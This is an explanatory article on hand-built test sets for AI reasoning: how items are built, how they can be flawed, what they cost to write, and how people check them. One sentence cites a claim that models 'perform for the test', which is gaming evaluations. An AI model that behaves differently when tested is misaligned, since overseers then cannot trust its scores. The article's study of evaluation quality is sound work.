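# Hand-built test sets for AI reasoning: what they cost to write and check, and how far they can be trusted

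## What a hand-built evaluation set is

A test set for an AI model is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with known answers, which developers keep out of the model's training data. Evaluators put each question to the model, mark the responses and report a score, usually the share of right answers. Researchers call such a test a benchmark, which Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) define in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* as a combination of test datasets and metrics that represents some task or ability, and that a research community typically chooses as a shared way of comparing models. How well 500 questions represent "programming" or "reasoning" depends a good deal on whether the questions are sound. In a hand-built set, people write or pick the questions one at a time, and usually other people check them.

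Companies and regulators also rely on these scores. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, rates the risks of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. One rating concerns how far a model can act on its own, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists a set of programming tasks among the evaluations behind it. Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, point to several provisions of the EU AI Act that rely on benchmarks, including the one for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) objects to this reliance, arguing that benchmarks miss the ways in which models "perform for the test".

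### The parts of an item

An item is one question or task in a test set, plus whatever an evaluator needs to grade it. Here is an invented example.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A ferry that holds 9 cars is at the north bank of a river, where 40 cars are waiting. What is the smallest number of times it must cross the river, counting empty trips, to bring every car to the south bank? |
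| Answer key | 9 |
| Rationale | Four loaded trips carry only 36 cars, so the ferry needs 5. It comes back empty after each of the first 4. 5 + 4 = 9. |
| Grading rule | Read the last line of the response. Accept 9, in figures or words, with or without a unit. Mark anything else wrong. |

The model sees only the question. The rationale is for the people who check the item and is not used in marking. A checker who expected the answer to be 5 can use it to find the step they missed, or the step where the author went wrong.

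Grading rules vary with the kind of answer. For multiple choice, a program compares the model's letter with the answer key. For a number or a formula, a program or a second language model judges whether the response matches the key. For long free-form answers, graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points.

Programming items use a set of automatic tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench, the collection from which OpenAI drew its programming tasks, each item starts from a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before anyone fixed the problem, and it has to edit the code. Evaluators then run two groups of tests that are hidden from the model, and the edit has to pass both. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second passes both before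 and after the original repair, so it shows whether the model's edit broke something unrelated. The original programmer's repair, known as the gold patch, serves roughly the same purpose as a rationale because it proves that at least one solution exists.

### Hand-written, harvested and generated items

A hand-written item is one that a person composed for the test. All 448 questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, are hand-written. According to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, 61 people who held or were working towards doctorates wrote the questions from scratch and explained the right answer and every wrong option.

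A harvested item comes from existing material. MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, uses questions that students collected from free online sources. SWE-bench also uses harvested items, taken from 12 open-source software projects.

A generated item comes from a program or a language model. A few lines of code could turn the ferry question into ten thousand questions by changing the 40 and the 9 and recomputing the key. Mixtures are common. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, includes extra harvested questions with wrong options that the model GPT-4-Turbo wrote and people reviewed.

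Some test sets are hard to classify. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts six physics test sets by the source of their questions, separating exercises and exams from original questions written by specialists. It groups PHYBench with the exercises, even though physics students proposed its questions, because its problems were about as hard as those in the other exercise sets.

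Labels like "human-verified" are more confusing, because they describe how items were checked but not where they came from. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers screened 1,699 harvested tasks, which they had not written, and OpenAI kept 500. Screening can remove items that look bad, but it can't change what the material was written for. Programmers wrote the reports and tests in these tasks for one another, often in the middle of a long discussion. They wrote the tests to confirm one particular repair, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, and were not trying to define what every correct repair must do.

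### A short history

Linguists and logicians wrote the first sets, which were small. These sets are of historical interest now, but their makers ran into many of the same difficulties as the makers of much newer sets. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), a team of linguists compiled FraCaS between December 1993 and January 1996 to test whether a program can tell if one statement follows from others. One of its 346 problems gives the premise "No delegate finished the report on time" and asks whether no delegate finished the report. The key is "Don't know", because somebody may have finished it late, and a short note, an early form of rationale, explains the grammatical reason.

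Even FraCaS had an untidy answer key. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, counted 41 answers that were not a plain yes, no or don't know (one is "At most two") and four problems with no question. Perhaps nobody had needed to notice these irregularities, since the FraCaS project, according to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), never evaluated a system on its own problems.

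In the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010, a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, it reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and has to say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Levesque thought that a program would need common sense to get both versions right.

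Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Ernest Davis wrote most of the published schemas in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. Marking a response was trivial, but deciding whether a schema was any good was much harder, because a program might get it right without any common sense. For example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast was no use, since "racecar" and "fast" appear together in ordinary text. No program did much better than chance at a competition in 2016, but one had reached 90% by November 2019. Kocijan and colleagues, three of whom had helped to build or promote the challenge, concluded that solving the schemas had not required common-sense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in an email to Davis in 2011.

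The second step was to make the sets much larger, because researchers were turning to systems that learn from examples and needed far more than a few hundred sentences. SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018) use much the same kind of question as FraCaS, but paid online workers wrote the sentences, and each set has hundreds of thousands of pairs. Haruta (2022) names these two among the large sets that brought the task into use for evaluating deep-learning models. The workers needed no special training, which made the scale affordable but limited how hard the questions could be.

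Language models then became too good for questions that an ordinary reader can answer. MMLU, from 2020, reused exam questions up to professional level. After that, test makers asked specialists to write new questions. GPQA's questions are meant to be too hard for non-specialists, even with web access. FrontierMath covers advanced mathematics, and CritPt covers research physics. Humanity's Last Exam admitted only questions that the models of the day got wrong. Having specialists write new questions is the current approach, and it is expensive because few people can write or check them.

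### How an item can be flawed

A flawed item is one that marks some right answers wrong, or some wrong answers right, or that has no single right answer. The ferry question can go bad in at least five ways:

- Wrong key: the author forgets the empty trips and enters 5.
- Ambiguous question: it asks how many "trips" the ferry makes, and some readers count there-and-back as one.
- Missing condition: it leaves out where the ferry starts. From the south bank the answer is 10.
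- Test too strict: the marking program accepts "9" and rejects "nine".
- Test too lax: the program accepts any response with a 9 in it, so "the ferry holds 9 cars, so 5 crossings" passes.

Published sets contain all of these. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam reused to test language models. Its authors found the errors by rechecking every question that at most one model had answered correctly. Using a real exam therefore doesn't guarantee a correct key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, trace another bad item to scanning software. A Thai exam question asked for the number of nouns in a passage. The answer was seven, but the software had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, so the right answer was missing from the options.

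Their example of ambiguity is a safety test item that asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, and a good model should avoid the ethnic stereotype. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

Missing conditions are hard to spot because an expert fills them in without noticing. One CritPt problem asks for the lowest energy of a standard model of interacting spins, with all the coupling strengths equal to 1. Physicists write that model in two conventions, one with spin operators half the size of the other's, so the two energies differ by a factor of four. The problem did not specify the convention. Ansari and colleagues count a missing condition as a flaw only if the answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the question, which seems fair.

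Over-strict marking can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grading program that Truong and colleagues examined accepted $7 and rejected $7.00. In PHYBench, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6·P/18. A model answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity (multiply top and bottom by √6), and got zero.

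Programming tests can check for requirements that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`. The problem report never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses a different one fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests check for repairs to three.

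Lax tests let incomplete work pass. OpenAI found tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a later programming set, that cover too little of the requested feature. Rubrics have the same weakness. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a paper on medical benchmarks, lists among rubric faults the "hackable" rubric, which lets a response gain points without becoming more correct.

A bad grading rule can do more damage than a wrong answer key for a single item, because it can invalidate every item it is used to grade. Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions and found that about 30 were invalid. Grading was at fault in more than 90% of those.

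They also push scores in different directions. Suppose that 50 of 500 items have wrong keys or tests that no fair solution can pass. A model that solves every item correctly will score 90%, and a reader will mistake the missing 10% for a weakness in the model. Lax tests push scores up and are probably harder to find, because auditors with little time start from the items that a strong model failed, as Ansari and colleagues did for four of their six sets, and so never see the items where a wrong answer passed.

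For safety decisions, scores that are too low may be the bigger worry, because a developer that relies on them could think a model is less capable than it is. In 2024 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench had systematically underestimated how well models could program on their own, because some of its tasks were impossible. Flawed questions can also change rankings. About 5% of GSM8K's questions were invalid, and Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second after other researchers revised the set.

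### Saturation, contamination and private sets

Even a set with no flawed items eventually saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that the set no longer separates them. The Winograd schemas had more or less reached this point by the end of 2019.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Harvested items are especially at risk because they were public before the test existed. When an item is unfair, a model trained on its answer can also beat a better model that wasn't. For example, one SWE-bench Verified task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report did not clearly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning showed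 that it had learned of the parameter from the software's later history.

The usual defence is a private set, which its makers don't publish so that nobody can train a model on it. In 2015, before today's language models existed, Davis wrote 60 more Winograd schemas for the coming competition and never published them. OpenAI now says it will invest in privately authored tests and has asked others to do the same.

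But when parts of a test set are secret, outsiders can't correct them. Ansari and colleagues had the questions of CritPt but not its official answers, so their physicists had to derive the answers themselves. They could find the time and the right specialists for only 56 of the 70 problems.

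## What it costs to write one item

Most of the cost of a hand-built set is people's time. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, names mathematicians' pay as the main cost of Open Problems, a companion set of unsolved questions. But some of that time goes on drafts that never reach the released set, so the price of an item is more than the price of writing it:

Cost per released item = (writing cost per draft + reviewing cost per draft) / yield + fixed costs / number of released items

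The yield is the share of drafts that end up in the released set. Fixed costs stay about the same however many items there are. They include recruiting authors, writing their instructions and building the software that marks responses.

Suppose an author charges $100 an hour and spends four hours on a draft, and two reviewers at the same rate each spend an hour on it. The draft costs $600. If half the drafts are kept, each released item takes two drafts and costs $1,200, so a set of 300 items costs $360,000. Fixed costs of $90,000 for recruitment and software would add $300 an item.

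The yield has a large effect on the total. This table keeps the $600 draft and leaves out fixed costs.

| Yield | Drafts needed for 300 items | Cost per released item | Cost of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | $600 | $180,000 |
| 75% | 400 | $800 | $240,000 |
| 50% | 600 | $1,200 | $360,000 |
| 25% | 1,200 | $2,400 | $720,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 | $6,000 | $1,800,000 |

A drop of ten percentage points in yield raises the cost per item much more when the yield is already low. Going from 100% to 90% adds $67 per item, while going from 20% to 10% adds $3,000.

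The formula includes the full cost of review for every draft, so it slightly overestimates the cost of an item. If a quick check caught all the bad drafts in the 50% case before any reviewer saw them, each failure would cost $400 instead of $600, and a released item would cost $1,000.

Some failures come to light only after release, when the builder has already paid for all the work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the institute removed 12 FrontierMath problems and corrected another 135, each of which took further hours of work.

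### Disclosed hours and pay

Builders seldom publish a whole budget. They more often give the hours worked, an hourly rate or a price per question, so anyone using the formula has to guess the rest.

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, released the programming test set FrontierCode in June 2026. It tests whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into the software, would accept a model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers built its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. That is at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. The paper doesn't give a pay rate, but at $100 an hour a task would cost at least $4,000 and the set at least $600,000. Maintainers of well-known software could probably ask for more.

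A FrontierCode task takes at least 120 times as long to write as one of Ernest Davis's Winograd schemas, although it is also much larger than a schema, which is a sentence with a pronoun in it.

The task description is deliberately short, so little of that time can go into writing it. Much of the time goes into the grading. The author first writes down the reason for every criterion in the rubric. Then the author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a bad solution past the grader, to find tests that are too lax. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the original, to find tests that are too strict. Finally, the author uses four more solutions of varying quality to check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100%.

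An experienced lead then reviews the task over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher gives it a final review. Most tasks go back for revision more than once. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false positive rate, the rate at which it accepts wrong solutions, is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Cognition made that measurement on its own product, but the procedure directly targets the faults that OpenAI found in the older programming sets.

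Pay rates are easier to find. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares the cost of answers from models and from people, reports that GPQA's specialists earned about $100 an hour. Three other projects disclosed what they paid: *ResearchQA* (2025), on research questions in 75 fields, and two legal sets, *KoBLEX* (2025) and *ACORD* (2025).

| Set | Workers | Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Science specialists | Writing and validating questions | About $100 |
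| KoBLEX | Korean legal experts | Revising and evaluating questions | About $30 |
| ResearchQA | Mostly PhD students | Rating questions and rubrics | $25 |
| ACORD | Students working under attorneys | Scoring how well contract clauses fit a query | $20 to $35 |

Only the GPQA rate covers writing questions from scratch. The other rates are for checking or labelling, so they are poor guides to what an author would charge.

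The price per item can also mislead. *KoBLEX* paid each expert about $75 to revise 20 questions and evaluate 60 others. That is less than a dollar a question, but the language model GPT-4o had drafted them, and the estimated 2.5 hours for the job left under two minutes for each. Careful checking takes longer. *Cost-of-Pass* estimates that an expert needs about 35 minutes, or $58, to answer one GPQA question. A reviewer who solves a question like that before judging it has used more than half of the hour in the worked example.

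Epoch AI paid FrontierMath's question writers by the question. Its 2024 job advertisement, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered $300 for the easiest questions that met its criteria and up to $1,000 for the hardest. The institute expected a full-time writer to contribute 30 to 100 questions over the project and earn about $10,000 a month.

If a month is 160 hours, that comes to about $62 an hour. An author who earned all of it from these payments would deliver 10 to 33 questions a month and spend roughly 5 to 16 hours on each, including time lost on failed drafts. But the payments were advertised as a bonus. If authors also received basic pay, they were delivering fewer questions and spending longer on each.

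When a builder pays only for accepted questions, writers are not paid for rejected drafts and will presumably want a higher price for the accepted ones. The fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath is an extreme case. Scientific American reported that a mathematician would earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. A mathematician who expected the model to fail on one problem in three would expect to earn $2,500 per attempt on average.

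### Imputed values and outside guesses

Some quoted prices are estimates rather than records of actual spending. CUAD, a set of 510 contracts in which legal annotators marked the important clauses, is priced at over $2 million. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *CUAD*, calculated this by multiplying 9,283 pages by four reviews per page, five to ten minutes per review and $500 an hour. They call the estimate conservative, but it isn't quite a lower bound, because their inputs give anything from about $1.5 million to $3.1 million.

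The hourly rate matters more. $500 is at the low end of what large American law firms charge their clients, but law students did the labelling, and experienced lawyers checked it. At the $20 to $35 an hour that *ACORD* paid its students, the same work would have cost between $62,000 and $217,000. That estimate is too low, because lawyers did some of the work. Still, the $2 million is closer to what a client might pay a firm for the work than to what another team should budget for a similar set.

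GDPval is a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, which OpenAI built with people who do those jobs. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimated from outside OpenAI that it cost at least $500,000. They took 30 tasks per occupation and five reviews per task, the average OpenAI had reported. They assumed that each review lasted 109 minutes and that reviewers earned the average wage for their occupation. The total was $566,296, or about $430 for each of the 1,320 tasks.

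This estimate covers only the reviewing cost in the formula. Wan and colleagues left out the cost of writing because OpenAI had published no times for it, and they made no allowance for discarded tasks. They also took the 109 minutes from a different job, reviewing a model's answer to a finished task. They rate their confidence as low to medium and think the true cost was probably higher, which seems right. They had a stake in the figure, since they were comparing GDPval with generated questions of their own that cost under $1,000, but they grant that GDPval's tasks are better.

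The estimate of $25 to $50 for a puzzle in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is weaker still. ARC's puzzles show a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule. The estimate comes from *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They had no published costs to use, so they assumed that a puzzle takes 30 to 60 minutes to design and that the designer earns $50 an hour. They priced a GSM8K problem the same way, at $8 to $12, or 10 to 14 minutes of work.

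Neither guess includes a separate cost for review or allows for failed drafts. With one hour of review at the same rate and a yield of 50%, the ARC puzzle would cost $150 to $200. Ma and colleagues compare their guesses with the cost of their own generated puzzles, which is under two cents each. That gap is so large that a fourfold error hardly affects the comparison, but the error would matter a good deal to somebody planning to commission a thousand puzzles.

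### Costs that budgets leave out

A test set can look cheap because some of its makers worked unpaid. Twelve experienced attorneys worked on *ACORD* for free. Each query-clause pair got one score from a student and two from attorneys, and panels of three to six lawyers settled disagreements. The student wages therefore paid for about a third of the first round of scoring and none of the second. Another team could use the same method for the same money only if it also found a dozen lawyers willing to work for free.

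Credit can replace payment. Humanity's Last Exam offered its contributors authorship as well as shares of a prize pool, while the mathematicians who wrote the Leipzig benchmark were unpaid. If everyone in the worked example volunteered, the budget would fall by $360,000, but the 600 drafts would still take 3,600 hours of work.

Co-authorship also appeals to some people much more than others. A university chemist may give up a weekend for another publication, but a practising surgeon probably won't. A builder who offers co-authorship instead of money may easily get questions about academic subjects but struggle to get questions about anything else.

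Organisers often leave out their own time too. A Cognition researcher reviewed every FrontierCode task by hand, in addition to the maintainers' 40 hours. MirrorCode, a set that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Tom Adamczewski, who works on it at Epoch AI, was the main person on the project with much engineering experience, and he thinks three engineers would have sped it up a lot. This kind of work isn't invoiced, but a set may not get built without it.

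Finding and training people is a fixed cost. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks, every candidate author took an exam in their own field and then did a piece of trial work, which a senior specialist reviewed. The project bore the cost of that review even when the candidate failed. Of the 46 people who signed up to rate questions for *ResearchQA*, 31 finished. CUAD's law students each had 70 to 100 hours of training before they labelled a contract, which would come to 1,400 to 2,000 hours for a team of 20.

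FrontierMath's fourth tier had different fixed costs. Epoch AI brought several dozen mathematicians together for a two-day symposium to finish the problems and gave them travel stipends. To keep the problems out of training data, contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and communicated only through the messaging app Signal. Scientific American explained that a language model might scan ordinary email and learn from it.

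Fixed costs like these add the most per item when a set is small. The $90,000 in the worked example adds $300 to each of 300 items, but it would add $1,800 to each of 50, more than the $1,200 for writing and reviewing each one. Spending may also continue after release. Cognition's leaderboard has already moved on to FrontierCode 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Why items cost more as models improve

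To delay saturation, builders need questions that current models still often get wrong. Fewer people can write these, and those who can tend to charge more. They also spend longer on each question, as do the reviewers, who need nearly as much expertise as the writers. Builders also have to discard more of the drafts, because current models can solve more of them.

The effects of these changes multiply. If the hourly rate in the worked example doubles to $200, the work on each draft doubles to 12 hours, and the yield halves to 25%, a draft costs $2,400. A released item then costs $9,600, eight times as much as before. FrontierMath's published rates have risen by about as much. The $7,500 reward for a fourth-tier problem is seven and a half times the top rate advertised the year before.

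Companies that buy training data have seen something similar. Matt Shumer, who runs the start-up Otherside AI, told Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, that data at a middle-school level used to be good enough, but that companies had since moved up through high school and college to experts. The head of CareYaya, which was building a training tool for dementia carers, said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year. This evidence comes from executives describing their own costs, not from a survey. But these companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists, so the makers of test sets are probably bidding against them for the same people.

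Paying the right person doesn't always produce a good question. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, says the hard part of Open Problems is thinking of a suitable problem. It must be unsolved and reasonably interesting, and a computer program must be able to check any proposed solution. He doesn't find AI systems very good at coming up with such problems.

Test builders can sometimes make items harder without paying a rarer kind of expert. In MirrorCode, the builder can choose a bigger program for the model to copy. Candidate programs range from around ten lines of code to tens of millions, and the original program supplies the right outputs at every size. This works because the task is precisely defined. It is hard to see how anyone would do the same for legal advice or a medical diagnosis.

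Even so, the MirrorCode team misjudged the difficulty. Adamczewski had meant the set to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before it came out. In one, they rebuilt a text-conversion program of about 16,000 lines, a job he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

### Whether the most expensive sets are worth it

On Epoch AI's podcast, the host asked Burnham and Adamczewski to answer the pessimists. Builders put a great deal of effort into sets like FrontierMath and hope they will last, he said, but the best models catch up within a year or two. If a replacement costs millions of dollars and the gains are modest, it is fair to ask how long anyone can keep replacing them.

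Adamczewski agreed that costs are rising but suspected that the benefits are rising too, because knowing what a powerful system can do matters more than knowing what a weak one can do. He argued that if every other test set were saturated, the one team with a set that still worked would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggested judging the cost of benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue.

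By that standard the sums are small. A $2 million set would cost 0.02% of a company's revenue of $10 billion. But a university or government agency has no such revenue, and if it takes money from AI companies, it will depend on the firms whose models it tests. Epoch AI partly avoids this dependence by selling access to the programs that check answers to Open Problems and putting the proceeds towards new problems. Anyone can buy access, though, including AI companies.

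Burnham's best example is GPQA, which was expensive because specialists reviewed one another's questions and also tried questions from outside their own fields. It came out at the end of 2023 and, by his account, wasn't really saturated until the winter of 2025. Some mathematics sets that were supposed to be hard became useless as soon as OpenAI released o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering.

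The example shows that an expensive set can outlast a big change in how models work. I am less sure that the expense made it last, because models like o1 improved especially quickly at mathematics, and GPQA is a science test. A longer life does lower the monthly cost. The $360,000 set in the worked example costs $15,000 per month of use if it lasts two years, and $60,000 if it lasts six months.

Burnham also argued that a set can be worth having even if models saturate it on release, because people then know for certain that models can do those tasks. That is true, but a few sample tasks would show much the same thing for far less money. He himself recommends trying a task on a current model first, releasing a small batch of hard items, and giving up on the project if models solve them.

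The host also objected that if a set takes six months to build, models may have overtaken it by the time it is ready. This objection is harder to answer with a bigger budget. Adamczewski replied that builders can hire more people for work that divides easily, such as writing questions, and that AI tools already speed up much of the rest. A hundred mathematicians can work on a hundred problems at once. Reviewing the questions is more of a bottleneck, at least at Epoch AI, where Burnham reviews every submission to Open Problems himself.

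## How people check questions and answers

A reviewer may spend two minutes or 50 hours on an item, depending mostly on how much of the author's work the reviewer repeats. In the ferry question (40 cars, 9 to a load, how many crossings?), an author who forgot the empty return trips would enter 5 as the answer. Some checks would catch this error and others probably wouldn't.

### Writing the solution out

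The check that takes the least extra work is to have the question's author write out a full solution, because the author has already done most of the thinking and the builder doesn't have to find anyone else. Writing it out helps because people skip steps in their heads that are harder to skip on paper. The mathematicians who built the Leipzig benchmark, a set of 100 research-level questions, entered each answer first and the worked solution later. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, report that in several cases writing the solution revealed a mistake in the question's construction, and the author corrected the answer.

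In *PHYRD* (2026), a test of whether models can reproduce and extend results in theoretical physics, each step of a solution lists its premises, its result and the earlier steps it depends on. This makes a missing argument easier to see. Checkers also try numerical cases, which can show that a formula is wrong but can't prove it right.

An author who writes out a solution can still repeat a mistake they made in their head. For example, "40 divided by 9 is 4.4, so the ferry needs 5 crossings" looks like a complete solution. Writing the solution out is also unlikely to expose a missing condition.

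### Reading someone else's solution

The next quickest check is for a second person to read the question, the answer key and the rationale. A reader can catch algebra slips, gaps in the argument and answers to a slightly different question from the one asked. In the previous section's worked example, this took one hour, compared with four hours to write the draft.

The weakness of this check is anchoring. A reader who has already seen an answer tends to judge whether the argument supports it, and may never solve the question independently. Someone reading the ferry rationale will probably check the division, find it correct and pass the item.

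Expert review can miss many flawed problems. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and other systems of many particles, written by an international panel of professors and postdocs. Each problem's author explained the answer in writing so that others on the panel could easily verify it. Once all the models available to the panel had failed to solve a problem, another author reviewed the problem and its solution. In 2026, Ansari and colleagues went through all 50 problems and found 30 flawed. They repaired 29 and dropped one.

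Some of those repairs only added an assumption that the original authors may have thought obvious, and another team might have counted fewer flaws. Even so, the reviewers must have missed a lot. If authors repaired every flaw that a reviewer found, at least 30 flaws got past review. That would be 60% of the flaws even if all 50 drafts had started out flawed.

In their own audit, Ansari and colleagues had each reviewer outline an approach to the problem before reading the reference solution. This takes longer than only reading the solution but much less time than solving the problem, and it gives the reviewer something to compare the solution with.

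### Solving the question blind

In a blind solve, a second person answers the question without seeing the answer key. A blind solver would probably get 9 for the ferry question, and the mismatch with the key of 5 would reveal that the key is wrong. If the question asked for "trips" and the key were 9, a solver who counted each round trip as one trip would answer 5, which would reveal the ambiguity.

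*PHYRD* lists three possible causes when a solver's answer doesn't match the reference: the solver made an error, the wording is ambiguous, or the reference solution is defective. Its procedure therefore sends the whole attempt to a joint review, including any parts the solver couldn't finish. If the review changes the question, somebody has to solve the new version blind. This usually requires a new solver, because the first may already have learned the answer.

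The main objection to blind solving is its cost. The data company Surge AI used it for every problem in Riemann-Bench, a private set of 25 mathematics problems drawn from the problem writers' own research, which had routinely taken those writers weeks to solve. Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Riemann-Bench* that two experts had to solve each problem from scratch before confirming it. One expert estimated that a sample problem would take 40 to 50 hours. If that is typical, the 50 blind solves took 2,000 to 2,500 hours. At $100 an hour, checking alone would cost $8,000 to $10,000 per problem. The sample may be harder than most, but people who can solve such problems may also charge more than $100 an hour.

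These costs will rise if test builders turn to longer tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says the old recipe, in which tasks took human experts several hours, is obsolete, and suggests much longer tasks as one replacement. Checking a three-week task by solving it blind takes about three weeks. The unsolved questions in Open Problems can't be checked this way.

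Some builders save effort by having only a sample of items solved. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, blind solvers tried 20 of the 67 items in one group and reproduced the stored answer for 19. If the 20 were a random sample, about three of the 67 answers would be in doubt, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter. A sample can show that a set has many faults, but it can't fix any in the 47 items that nobody tried.

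Blind solving can also miss faults in the grading rule. A person comparing "nine" with a key of "9" will accept it, but a marking program may not. Builders can catch this with little effort by running the blind solver's answer through the real program. In CMT-Benchmark, authors could test their own answers this way, but an author is likely to write the answer in the same form as the key. A correct blind answer also doesn't show whether the program accepts wrong ones.

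### Asking people from other fields

GPQA's specialists also tried questions from outside their own subjects. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI says this showed whether the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

People from outside a field can help identify questions that are easier than they look. A physicist who keeps getting chemistry questions right may be eliminating implausible options or finding the answers on the web. One right answer is weak evidence that a question is too easy, because someone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Three outsiders guessing independently would all be right on only about one question in 64, so three right answers are a good reason to check the wording.

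When outsiders fail, the result is harder to interpret, because the question may be hard or its answer key may be wrong. The check is therefore useful only if someone in the field also checks the question. If a chemist reaches the answer in the key and physicists don't, the question is probably both sound and difficult.

### Settling disagreements

The expert adjudicator who settles disagreements between reviewers is often the most expensive person in the process. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic re-check of Humanity's Last Exam, drew its experts from two independent suppliers and used its own specialists as adjudicators.

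A majority vote is a poor way to settle a technical question, though it would be cheaper than using an adjudicator. If two of three solvers forget the ferry's empty trips, the wrong answer wins two to one. An adjudicator can read all three solutions and see what the third solver noticed.

Adjudicators also need a rule for cases they can't settle. *HLE-Verified* leaves doubtful items out, arguing that a flawed item can distort comparisons between models, while losing a good one mainly reduces coverage. A faulty rationale alone doesn't disqualify an item, since graders usually mark only the final answer. Leaving out doubtful items seems sensible, but it has two drawbacks. If it lowered the yield in the worked example from 50% to 45%, each released item would cost $1,333 instead of $1,200. And experts probably disagree most about the hardest questions, so leaving out every disputed item would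 make a set easier.

An adjudicator normally sees only the disputed items. If both reviewers accept a wrong key, there is nothing to adjudicate.

### How mathematicians built the Leipzig benchmark

The Leipzig benchmark used several of these checks, and its makers recorded the results of most of them. Between 1 April and 15 May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote questions for it. They did most of the work in May, when 35 of them met in Leipzig for a workshop that lasted three days. The Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences hosted it.

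The contributors received no payment for their questions, but the institute covered visitors' travel and accommodation and the cost of running the models during the project. If each participant worked three eight-hour days, the workshop alone took about 840 hours of their time, or more than eight hours a question. At $100 an hour, that time would be worth $84,000. Some of those hours went on talks and discussions, but the estimate leaves out the contributors' work before and after the workshop.

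Ruhr University Bochum's *Large Language Models Solve High-Level Math Problems* (2026) describes the questions as no less complex than those in doctoral dissertations. Each needed a single, well-defined answer that its author knew but that no journal had explicitly published, and its difficulty couldn't come from computation alone. Contributors could build only on publicly accessible research, so that a model wouldn't fail merely because it had never seen the source material. Many found this frustrating because they would have preferred to write about their current work.

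The guidelines required answers that nobody could guess, even with multiple tries. This was hard for several questions because they turned out to have very few possible answers.

Every question went through three submission stages (W1 to W3) and then an audit (A1 to A3).

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| W1 | The author entered a question and its answer. |
| W2 | Five AI models tried the question. It could go forward only if at most three of them gave the author's answer. |
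| W3 | The author added a worked solution and references. |
| A1 | Contributors looked at one another's questions together with the models' responses. |
| A2 | After the workshop, a language model reviewed every submission for typos, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning. |
| A3 | Authors looked again at their questions if no model had solved them. |

Stage W2 was mainly meant to keep out easy questions, but it also worked as a cheap blind solve. After seeing the models' replies, many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, even when the question had already qualified. The stage could not correct a wrong key if the author was sure of it. A wrong key makes a question more likely to qualify, because a model that solves the question correctly will not match the key.

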